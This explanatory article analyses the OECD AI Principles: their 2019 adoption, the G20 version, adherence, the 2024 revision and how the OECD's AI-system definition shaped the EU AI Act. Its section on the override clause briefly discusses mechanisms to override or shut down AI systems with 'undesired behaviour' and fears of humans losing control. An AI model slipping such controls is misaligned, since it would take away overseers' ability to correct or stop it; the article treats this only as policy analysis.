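# The OECD AI Principles: the 2019 Recommendation, its 2024 revision and its effect on law

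## What governments agreed in 2019, and what kind of commitment it is

The OECD AI Principles consist of five values-based principles for everyone involved with artificial intelligence (AI) and five policy recommendations for governments. They form the core of the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council, the governing body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD sets policy standards for its members, which are mostly high-income countries. It had 36 members at the time and now has 38. The Recommendation was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. The Council rewrote its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023 and revised much of the rest in May 2024, in large part because of generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, audio or video.

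No court enforces the Recommendation, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. It can only have an effect in other ways, such as when legislators copy its wording into statutes or officials base national strategies on it. How much effect to expect depends on what governments promised in 2019 and how firmly they promised it.

### Decisions and Recommendations

The OECD Council's two main instruments are Decisions, which are legally binding on all members except those that abstain when the Council adopts them, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. A note published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Recommendations as political commitments that "entail an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". Adherents are the parties that have formally committed themselves to the text, and can include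 OECD members, other governments and the European Union.

Adherents committed themselves in 2019 to the following provisions.

| No. | Heading in 2019 | Content in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet, and towards less inequality |
| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
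| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the outcome |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe throughout their life, keep records and manage risks |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for principles 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public funding and open datasets |
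| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Develop infrastructure and safe ways to share data |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Allow controlled testing, and review existing rules |
| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach skills and support displaced workers |
| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Share knowledge, and develop common technical standards and metrics |

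Most of the values-based principles apply to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who only deploy or operate it. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system is an AI actor, and so is the company that built it. The patient is a "stakeholder", a wider category that includes everyone a system affects. The policy recommendations are for governments alone, and much of their content is industrial policy on research funding, data and skills.

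### Obligation, precision and delegation

Lawyers call an instrument like this soft law, meaning that states agree to its rules and expect one another to follow them but are not legally bound to do so. Hard law, such as a statute, an EU regulation or a treaty in force, is legally binding. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat the difference as one of degree and measure it on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far states have authorized a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. Law is hard when it ranks high on all three scales and becomes softer as it drops on any of them, so a binding treaty with vague wording and no tribunal is also fairly soft.

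The Recommendation imposes little obligation, and the Council chose its verbs accordingly. In the 2019 text, the OECD Council "recommends" that Adherents implement the provisions, "calls on" AI actors to do the same, and "invites" other governments to take due account of them. It "instructs" only its own committee. The ten provisions use "should" and never "shall", the usual word for a treaty duty. Four times in the policy recommendations, the Council advises governments only to *consider* something, such as long-term public investment in research.

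Some provisions are more precise than others. Principle 1.3 is fairly specific, listing four purposes for which AI actors should give people information. The last is to let people harmed by an AI system challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under Principle 1.4, AI actors should be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions. But the Council set no thresholds, deadlines or formats, and it qualified nearly everything. Principles 1.2 to 1.5 all contain the phrase "consistent with the state of art" (mostly corrected to "the state of the art" in the 2024 revision), and "as appropriate" appears four times in the policy recommendations. A company that discloses very little could argue that its context called for no more, and nobody is responsible for judging whether it is right.

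The Council gave no court, regulator or complaints body any role. It told its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, to write practical guidance, run a forum for exchanging experience, and monitor implementation and report back within five years. The prospect of a report gives governments a small incentive to keep their promise to do their best. But the committee is made up of government delegates, so the Adherents are in effect reviewing themselves.

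### How the text was written, and why it does not bind

The OECD's work on AI policy began with a Technology Foresight Forum in 2016 and a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in 2017. In May 2018 the digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group to scope out possible principles. The group had more than 50 members from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. The OECD lists the group's chair as Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee the group advised.

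The experts met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February, during the World Government Summit. The committee, not the experts, drafted the Recommendation, using the group's output. It consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level about ten weeks later, a year after the decision to form the expert group.

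The OECD does not explain in its published history of the text why governments chose a Recommendation over a Decision. Its closest remark is that the standard should be "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time". The preamble also suggests that governments wanted flexibility. In it, the Council recognised that future uses of AI "may be hard to foresee" and wanted a policy environment that preserves incentives to innovate. It also noted that existing law on human rights, consumer protection, personal data, intellectual property and competition already applied to AI, though some of it might need review.

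Abbott and Snidal argue that states tend to prefer soft law when they cannot tell how a problem will develop, when binding rules would require them to give up too much sovereignty, or when they want an agreement quickly. All three conditions plausibly held for AI in 2019, though this is inferred from the circumstances, not from a record of what the negotiators thought. Soft law later made the Recommendation easier to revise. When the definition of an AI system needed replacing, the committee approved a new one on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November. A treaty change that needed ratification by dozens of parliaments could hardly have been made as quickly.

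There was also a precedent for an OECD Recommendation influencing statutes. In 1980 the OECD Council recommended guidelines on privacy and cross-border flows of personal data, which the preamble of the 2019 text cites. According to Project DISCO, a technology industry association's blog, those guidelines underlie many privacy laws and frameworks in the United States, Europe and Asia, and trade agreements refer to them. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act 1988 cites the OECD Council's recommendation as one of the grounds for legislating. In Europe, the guidelines' influence is hard to separate from that of a binding data protection convention, which the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened for signature in 1981. The precedent shows that non-binding OECD recommendations can lead to binding law, and the eight years Australia took suggest how long that might take.

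### The G20 version

The Recommendation reached governments outside the OECD within weeks. On 8 and 9 June 2019, trade and digital economy ministers from all members of the G20, the group of major economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan. Their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019) includes an annex, "G20 AI Principles", that reproduces all ten OECD provisions almost word for word, with American spelling.

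The G20 "supports" the five values-based principles but only "takes note of" the five policy recommendations. In diplomatic usage, "takes note of" means that governments have seen a text and promise nothing. In the body of the statement, the ministers called the recommendations "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

They also dropped everything around the ten provisions. The annex has no preamble or definitions, so it doesn't explain "AI system" or "AI actors", though it uses both terms. It omits the clauses in which the OECD Council recommends that governments implement the text, and those on follow-up, including the instruction to monitor and report. The G20 text is therefore softer than its source on each of Abbott and Snidal's scales, and its level of delegation falls to zero.

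At the Osaka summit later that month, G20 leaders declared that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles", which they described as drawn from the OECD Recommendation. In some later documents, the OECD has written that the leaders "endorsed" the principles, which is a stronger word than "welcome".

The verbs are weak, but the list of governments behind them was new. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) pointed out that same month in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD. The same is true of India. China matters most, because it and the United States are home to most of the leading AI developers, and a standard accepted by only one of them would have applied to only half the industry. The principles the G20 "supports" include Principle 1.2, under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic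 values". China and Russia put their names to that phrase, and may have found it easy to do so because the statement was non-binding, its terms were undefined, and nobody would report on it.

The G20 does not appear to have adopted the OECD's 2024 wording. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* records that in November 2025 the leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles and recalled their earlier declarations from New Delhi and Rio de Janeiro. The G20's principles are those in the 2019 annex. In May 2024, ten countries, not including China, and the European Union welcomed the "recently updated OECD AI principles" in the *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. Two versions are therefore in circulation, and the one that China, India and Russia support is the older, written before governments were concerned about generative AI.

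### Who has adhered, and who wrote the rules

Forty-two countries signed up to the principles in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists them as the 36 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe noted at the time that the signatories included the United States but not China or several EU states, including Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia.

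Few countries have adhered to the Recommendation since then. The OECD's (2024) five-year report to ministers counted 46 adhering countries as of December 2023, of which 38 were OECD members and eight were not (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine). Colombia and Costa Rica had adhered before they joined the OECD, so only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine were new. With the European Union, there were 47 Adherents in May 2024.

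The OECD's overview page still gives a total of 47 Adherents, but that figure looks out of date. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes it as one of ten non-member states to have done so. The total is 48 if the newspaper counted the European Union among the ten, or 49 if it did not, which would mean that another new Adherent has joined as well.

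Critics object that a group of mostly rich democracies has written rules for everyone else. In 2019, Daly and colleagues asked whether a few large powers would set the global agenda on AI ethics. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that the OECD AI Principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining momentum without most of the "Global Majority", by which they mean the countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation. They argue that this exclusion could widen existing inequalities.

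Other governments might have written a different text. The African Union, which has 55 member states, published a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. The environmental group covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and the water that data centres use. The last group includes the erosion of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity. The 2019 OECD text contains little on the environment or culture beyond a phrase on "protecting natural environments" and another on diversity.

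Defenders can answer that support for the text extends well beyond the OECD's members. Brazil, Argentina and Peru adhered at the start, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia chose to later, with no legal pressure to do so. Through the G20, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa accepted at least the values-based principles. Countries can also take part through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024 and is committed to putting the principles into practice. The OECD says the partnership has had 46 member countries since February 2026, including India, Serbia and Senegal, none of which was an Adherent at the end of 2023.

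These replies answer a complaint about how widely the Principles apply better than one about who wrote them. The G20 ministers took up the text 18 days after the OECD Council adopted it, and those from non-member countries made no substantive changes. Any bargaining affected only the verbs. Later Adherents also accepted a finished document, though those that had joined by 2024 were already Adherents when the Council revised it. The defence is weakest on Africa, where Egypt was the only Adherent at the end of 2023.

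## What the 2024 revision changed in the text

The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 3 May 2024. Ministers had before them the digital policy committee's five-year report, dated nine days earlier, which quotes the 2019 wording of each provision and gives reasons for changing it. The committee thought the Recommendation still "fit for purpose overall", so the Council kept all ten provisions in their old order, with "should" as the main verb, and made most of its changes by adding words. It shortened the preamble, replacing a list of named instruments, including the 1980 privacy guidelines, with a general reference to OECD standards.

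| No. | Main changes in May 2024 | Reason the OECD gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Adds environmental sustainability to the aims | Its importance had grown since 2019 |
| 1.2 | Puts the rule of law, human rights and privacy in the heading; adds misinformation, misuse and human oversight | Generative AI threatens privacy and makes convincing false content; people put systems to unplanned uses |
| 1.3 | Rewrites what people affected by a system should learn about it | "Clarifications" |
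| 1.4 | Adds override and repair, and information integrity | Fear of losing control of AI; harm to democratic processes |
| 1.5 | Takes over traceability and risk management from 1.4; adds business conduct, labour rights and intellectual property | Both duties apply to every principle; generative AI had sharpened concern about intellectual property |
| 2.1 | Adds open science and open-source tools | AI's development had depended on both |
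| 2.2 | Names data, computing power and connectivity | A more diverse set of users should have access to AI resources |
| 2.3 | Adds outcome-based rules and co-operation across jurisdictions | Governments' rules should be compatible |
| 2.4 | Adds social protection and better public services | The first helps displaced workers; the second is a potential benefit of AI |
| 2.5 | Replaces "metrics" with "indicators" | A clearer term |

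### False content, misuse and the environment

Under Principle 1.2, respect for human rights and democratic values now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". Under Principle 1.4, mechanisms should exist, "where technically feasible", to bolster information integrity. The OECD takes this to mean that AI should not damage people's ability to find accurate, evidence-based and varied sources. It was concerned that increasingly realistic synthetic content could distort public debate and markets or incite violence.

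The Council added respect for freedom of expression to both clauses but did not explain what a company should do when this conflicts with countering misinformation. Labelling a synthetic image helps counter misinformation with little restriction on expression, but removing a false political post is harder to reconcile with both aims.

In the 2019 text, AI systems were already supposed to remain safe under "foreseeable use or misuse". Under the revised Principle 1.2, AI actors should also have safeguards against intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside the intended purpose, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. This matters most for systems such as chatbots, whose makers never had a single purpose in mind.

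The environmental addition is two words in a list of aims. In its report, the OECD interpreted the principle broadly, writing that it "should be understood as endorsing" energy-efficient AI designs and discussing water use and greenhouse gas emissions. The text the Council adopted mentions none of these, and it does not suggest that companies running data centres should measure or disclose their electricity use.

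Principle 2.3 now says that governments should co-operate "within and across jurisdictions" to make their AI rules interoperable, meaning compatible with one another. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the update, describes the aim as regulations that "may be different but not conflicting". By 2024 the EU, Canada and Brazil were working on broad AI laws, while the United Kingdom and Israel preferred to leave AI to sectoral regulators, so the OECD could hardly have asked for identical rules.

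### The override clause

The 2024 revision added a clause to Principle 1.4 that calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission any AI system that threatens to do undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD tied this clause to discussions of humans losing control over AI systems, which it called a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

That origin fits poorly with how the OECD publicly presented the revision. *Evolving with innovation* describes the Principles as addressing tangible risks, such as misuse and privacy violations, "rather than hypothetical scenarios". Many people in 2024 would have called loss of control a hypothetical scenario. But people can accept the clause without believing in rogue AI, since a hospital also needs a way to switch off a faulty diagnostic tool.

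The override clause is broadly worded. A system can exhibit "undesired behaviour" without harming anyone, and the Council did not specify whether the behaviour must be undesired by the developer, the operator or the public. Principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 are addressed to "AI actors", but the override clause does not specify who should build the mechanisms. AI actors are responsible for them only through Principle 1.5, which makes them accountable for respecting the other principles.

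In its introductory note to the current text, the OECD describes override, repair and decommissioning "by human interaction". The provision itself does not include those words, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it. Decommissioning may be impossible in some cases, because a developer that has published a model for download cannot recall the copies.

### Why traceability and risk management moved

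In 2019 the Council put traceability and risk management under Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. The traceability clause began "To this end", referring to the goal of a safe system. The OECD later concluded that both duties apply to all the values-based principles and to every phase of a system's life, so the 2024 revision moved them to the principle on accountability.

The words "to this end" now follow a sentence about accountability for *all* the principles, so a company that screens job applicants with AI should keep records that would show whether the system treated people fairly, as well as whether it worked safely. The 2019 wording allowed such records but gave the company less reason to keep them.

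The move also changes counts of laws by principle. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) matches 74 types of regulatory requirement to the values-based principles to compare AI rules around the world. Re-sorting them to fit the new text raised accountability's share by 8 percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, although no government had changed a rule. Comparisons of counts from before and after May 2024 need to allow for this.

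The 2019 list of risks in Principle 1.5 covered privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The 2024 revision added human rights in general, labour rights and intellectual property. Labour rights already appeared among the values in Principle 1.2, but AI actors should now manage risks to them systematically. Intellectual property had appeared only in the preamble. The OECD noted that concern about it had "increased dramatically" with generative AI. One dispute is over training on unlicensed material, and Principle 1.5 does not settle whether such training infringes anyone's rights.

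AI actors should also "adopt responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for the expectation that companies identify and deal with the harm they are involved in, including through their suppliers and customers. The OECD had in mind co-operation with hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions, among others. The principle is vague, and Adherents asked for guidance on how to carry it out, so the OECD has since produced due diligence guidance for AI. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch called the guidance a useful resource but was disappointed that it did not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI, an omission it considers serious. OECD Watch had worked with unions and other civil society groups for two years to strengthen the guidance.

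### Whether the revision weakened Principle 1.3

Principle 1.3, on transparency, was one of the most precise provisions in 2019, so changes to its wording matter more than most. The Council changed three of the four purposes the principle lists for giving people information.

| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding of AI systems | No detail | Includes their "capabilities and limitations" |
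| Awareness of dealing with AI | Includes the workplace | Unchanged |
| Understanding, for people affected | They should be able to understand the "outcome" | "Where feasible and useful", they should get plain information on data sources, factors, processes "and/or logic", to understand the "output" |
| Challenge, for people adversely affected | They should be able to challenge the "outcome", using plain information on the factors and the logic | They should get information that enables them to challenge the "output" |

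If a bank refuses a woman a loan on the recommendation of an AI system, under the 2019 text she should be able to challenge the refusal based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the 2024 text, the bank should still give her information that enables a challenge, but the kind of information is no longer specified. A separate item now covers the plain explanation, which the bank can omit if it decides that explaining is not feasible or not useful. If the bank does explain, the wording "and/or" allows it to describe the data sources and leave out the logic.

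The change from "outcome" to "output" may also weaken her position. The output is the system's recommendation, whereas the outcome could be the refusal itself. If a bank officer made the final decision, the bank might argue that her complaint is about his judgement, not the AI. The drafters may only have wanted to match the definition of an AI system, which refers to "outputs".

The 2019 text provided for a plain explanation to people harmed by a system, and the revision extends this to everyone the system affects. The explanation can now cover sources of data, which the 2019 text did not mention, and "content", which includes a chatbot's output. Menaf, in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, says the new principle enhances transparency because AI actors should provide clear and meaningful information, but "meaningful information" was already in the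 2019 text. Giardini and Fritz say the purpose of the plain information moved from understanding to challenging, but it actually moved from challenging to understanding.

The refused applicant has lost less than it seems, because a bank whose model nobody could explain could already use the old qualifications about context and the state of the art as an excuse. The new condition makes that excuse explicit. It also adds a test of usefulness but does not specify whether the bank or the applicant decides what is useful. The item on challenges has no such condition, and it is hard to see how she could contest a refusal without knowing which factors counted against her. A legislator who copied the 2024 wording would be relying on regulators and courts to infer that she must be told those factors, which would be unnecessary under the 2019 wording.

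The OECD gave almost no reason for these changes. Its report to ministers mentions "some clarifications" of the information that AI actors should provide, but does not explain "where feasible and useful". A likely motive is that developers often cannot explain reliably and plainly how a large language model arrived at a particular answer. That would justify an exception for such models, but not for a credit-scoring formula whose factors the bank knows. The revised principle is therefore weaker on the point that matters most to people whom AI has harmed, though by less than a quick comparison suggests. The G20 AI Principles, which reproduce the 2019 text, still contain the stronger version.

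A second narrowing is easier to defend. AI actors should now manage risks of "harmful bias" rather than "bias". The OECD explained that it meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. In statistics, bias is any systematic error, and much of it is harmless, such as a model slightly overestimating delivery times everywhere. Still, a company has to look for bias before it can tell whether the bias is harmful, and the new wording gives a reluctant company a reason not to look. The Council made a similar but minor edit to Principle 2.1, on research, changing "inappropriate bias" to "harmful bias".

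### Whether it "addresses" generative and general-purpose AI

In the revised Recommendation, the terms "generative" and "general-purpose" appear only in the explanatory material around the preamble, definitions and ten provisions, not in those parts themselves. General-purpose AI means models that people can use for many tasks, such as large language models. In the OECD's announcement of the revision, however, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that it would help policymakers to keep pace with technology "by addressing general-purpose and generative AI".

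The Council addressed generative AI indirectly. It added "content" to the list of outputs in the definition of an AI system in November 2023, and to the list in Principle 1.3 in May 2024. The clauses on misinformation, misuse and intellectual property are worded generally, but the OECD justified each at least partly by the rise of generative AI.

The revision also changed the definition of an AI system's lifecycle. The 2019 definition included "model building", and the new one includes building models "and/or" adapting existing ones to specific tasks. Most businesses use general-purpose AI by adapting a model that another company trained. The new definition leaves no doubt that a company that only adapts models is an AI actor, with all the responsibilities that follow, although the OECD presented the new lifecycle as a simplification, "substantively the same but clearer".

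Because the revised Recommendation is worded generally, the OECD has been able to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, by interpreting the existing text. Rules written in 2024 for "generative AI" might have needed amending as soon as attention turned to agents. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) maps the features that existing definitions ascribe to agents onto the elements of the current definition of an AI system. The OECD's 2026 copy of the Recommendation records no revision after May 2024.

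The Recommendation has no provision specifically for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under Principle 1.5 of the Recommendation, AI actors should manage risks, where appropriate in co-operation with "suppliers of AI knowledge", and the definition of AI knowledge includes models. A developer that only licenses its model to others could therefore argue that it is a supplier and that its customers bear the main responsibility.

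That reading is probably wrong, because anyone who builds a model plays an active part in a lifecycle that includes building models. But the ambiguity matters in practice. A hospital that adapts a licensed language model to summarise patient records should manage the risks according to its "ability to act". It cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it depends heavily on what the developer chooses to disclose, and the Council called only for co-operation "as appropriate".

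Some Adherents had wanted more and, in their replies to the committee, suggested separate guidelines for developers and users and an assessment of how well the Principles apply to the most advanced models. They broadly agreed that more specific recommendations on generative AI would make the Principles more effective. The Council left such detail to practical guidance, which the committee can update without going back to ministers. Cormann's "addressing" is therefore accurate if it means that the Principles cover these systems, but the Principles contain no rules specific to them.

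### The next review

The Council also changed how often the committee must report. The 2019 text called for further reports "regularly" after the first one. The committee must now report within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that. This schedule is more specific, but ten years is a long interval for this subject. ChatGPT did not exist when the Council adopted the first version, and it prompted the revision five years later.

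These are only outer limits. The Council replaced the definition of an AI system about six months before the first report was due, and it could again amend the Recommendation before a report is due. If it does not, the committee's next report is due by 3 May 2029, and the one after that could come as late as 2039.

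## How the OECD definition of an AI system entered binding laws

The Recommendation has influenced binding law most visibly through its definition of an "AI system", which legislators in Europe, the United States and South Korea have copied in whole or in part. A definition matters more in a statute than in soft law because it determines which software the statute's duties apply to. The OECD has adopted two versions of the definition, and lawmakers have borrowed from both.

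| Part of the definition | OECD, May 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Unchanged | As in both |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | As in 2023 |
| What it does | "can" make its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As in 2023 |
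| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | As in 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As in 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As in 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

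### What the OECD changed in 2023

The OECD explained its changes in an article soon after adopting them, and in more detail in an explanatory memorandum published the following March (OECD, 2024).

The 2019 wording on objectives described large language models poorly, though it suited a route planner that someone had told to find the shortest trip. ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers, so no programmer writes them down. Objectives can also be implicit in hand-written rules. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which summarises the memorandum, gives the example of a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop". Its designers wanted to avoid accidents, but the code doesn't state that aim.

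The verb "infers" is the most important addition and the hardest to define. Engineers usually use "inference" for running a finished model on new input, as when a neural network labels a photograph "cat". The OECD explained the word in roughly this way in its first article, then added in the memorandum that "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the earlier phase in which developers build a model from data or other inputs. Under the first meaning, almost any program that applies a formula infers something, while the second concerns where the formula came from.

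The OECD also added "content" with generative AI in mind, although it considers content technically a subset of the outputs already listed. It replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments are not real, and to match other international texts. "Adaptiveness after deployment" describes systems that keep changing in use, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. These systems are difficult for regulators because the results of a safety test at release may not hold a year later.

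The OECD also dropped "designed to operate" from the clause on autonomy. Readers could have taken that phrase to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time, when the intended meaning was that systems differ in autonomy.

### From Paris to Brussels and back

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft defined an AI system as software developed with techniques listed in an annex and able to pursue "human-defined objectives" by generating content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The objectives and all the outputs except content match the OECD's 2019 text. The Commission added the annex, which covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods. A great deal of ordinary software might therefore qualify.

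Governments soon objected to the definition. Ireland worried that it could cover ordinary automated processes, according to comments compiled in autumn 2021 by the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws (Council of the EU, 2021). A Council compromise text that November limited the definition to systems that use "learning, reasoning or modelling", in order to exclude traditional software (Council of the EU, 2021).

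The US government's *US non paper on AI Act* (2022), an informal diplomatic document, then objected that the draft still included "hand-crafted rules-based systems". According to CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence*, Washington wanted a narrower definition in the spirit of the OECD's. AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022), from a lobby for American companies in Brussels, also asked for alignment with the OECD. This was an odd remedy for excessive breadth, because the OECD's 2019 definition easily covers hand-written rules. A rule that approves or refuses loans, for example, is a machine-based system making decisions for human-defined objectives.

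In December 2022, EU governments agreed on a position that deleted the annex but kept two of its families of techniques, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in the definition itself. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) highlighted two further conditions: a system must operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) also excluded systems that only execute rules written by people. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties.

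The European Parliament went further towards the OECD definition by dropping the list of techniques. Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that political groups and industry organisations had asked for this. But the Parliament's draft of 3 March 2023, reproduced in Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, already contained the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", neither of which was in the OECD definition at the time.

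The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and the EU institutions were still negotiating when the OECD replaced its definition on 8 November. They reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. Article 3(1) of the final Act follows the new OECD wording closely because, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 12*, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing Article 3(1).

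The OECD and the EU seem to have influenced each other's definitions. Four of the OECD's five additions, all but adaptiveness, had appeared earlier in EU drafts. The Commission's draft included "content", the governments' text included "infers", and the Parliament's included the wording on objectives and on physical environments. The OECD gave alignment with "the European Union and Japan" as a strategic reason for the update, and it revised the definition urgently, before finishing its five-year report.

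The OECD fitted its soft law partly to the AI Act while the Act was still being negotiated, so the Act is a poor example of soft law simply turning into hard law. The order of events does not show, however, that the OECD took each word from Brussels. An international technical standard listed "content" among AI outputs in 2022, and an OECD expert group had written of "model inference" in 2019. The people involved also overlapped, since 22 of the EU's 27 members belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work.

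The OECD definition describes autonomy as something that varies between AI systems. EU legislators made it a requirement in the final text of the AI Act, so a system with no autonomy is not an AI system under the Act. Adaptiveness is optional, because a system only "may" exhibit it.

### A spreadsheet rule, a credit score and a chatbot

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, split the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has objectives, infers how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or content, and can influence its environment through those outputs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the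 definition means.

Suppose a loan officer writes a spreadsheet rule that refuses any applicant whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. The rule runs on a machine, serves an implicit objective (avoiding bad debts) and produces a decision that affects someone. But it does not meet the definition's inference requirement, because recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's guidelines also give standard spreadsheets as an example of basic data processing, which is not AI.

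The bank might instead have 300 such rules, written by its most experienced staff, and a program that chains them together to reach a decision. The European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they reason from knowledge that doctors encoded. People wrote all the rules in both cases, but the larger program presumably differs because it combines them into conclusions nobody wrote down in advance. The Commission gives no test for how much combining is enough.

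The statistical credit score is harder to classify. The bank uses logistic regression, a decades-old technique, on records of past loans to find the weights for income, debts and missed payments that best predict default. The computer derives these weights from data without a person choosing them, and under recital 12, inference includes that ability. In 2022 the Council of the EU had listed logistic regression among machine learning methods.

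The European Commission's guidelines, however, exclude from the definition of an AI system those systems used to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission concedes that these systems can infer but considers them no more than basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign that a system belongs in this group. A bank could argue that its scoring formula fits this description.

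A narrower reading is probably better. The passage comes under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation, and its examples are tools that speed up a calculation, such as a model that approximates clouds within a weather forecast. A credit score, by contrast, makes a prediction about a person. Another exclusion, for simple prediction, covers cases like forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but a model that weighs several facts about each applicant does more than that. The bank would still have an official text to cite, and the question matters because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

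A chatbot easily meets the definition. Developers derive its model from vast amounts of text, its objectives are largely implicit, and it produces content. The model can stay fixed after release because adaptiveness is optional. In a paper on the EU's terminology, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez, Sanchez and a colleague likewise concluded that a definition listing "content" as an output already captures generative AI. However, the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model underneath the chatbot, and the guidelines do not discuss where the model ends and the system begins.

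### Whether the definition is too broad

*EU*, a note on the guidelines by the law firm Linklaters, calls the definition opaque and says the Commission has made it even less clear. Companies need to know whether a law applies before they build a product, but the Commission says that no automatic determination or exhaustive list is possible.

The OECD wrote in *What is AI?* that there is "no clear red line but a continuum" between AI and other software, and that anyone applying the definition in a specific context may need further criteria to narrow it. The OECD originally used the definition to set the scope of a non-binding text. An overly broad definition does little harm there, because a spreadsheet's owner who counts as an AI actor loses nothing when the responsibilities apply only "as appropriate".

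Defenders of the AI Act reply that the risk categories, not the definition, decide who has duties. The European Commission makes this argument itself, writing that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system, and its maker has almost nothing to do as a result. (The Commission slightly overstates the point: as adopted in 2024, the Act also asked every provider and deployer of AI systems to see to their staff's understanding of AI.)

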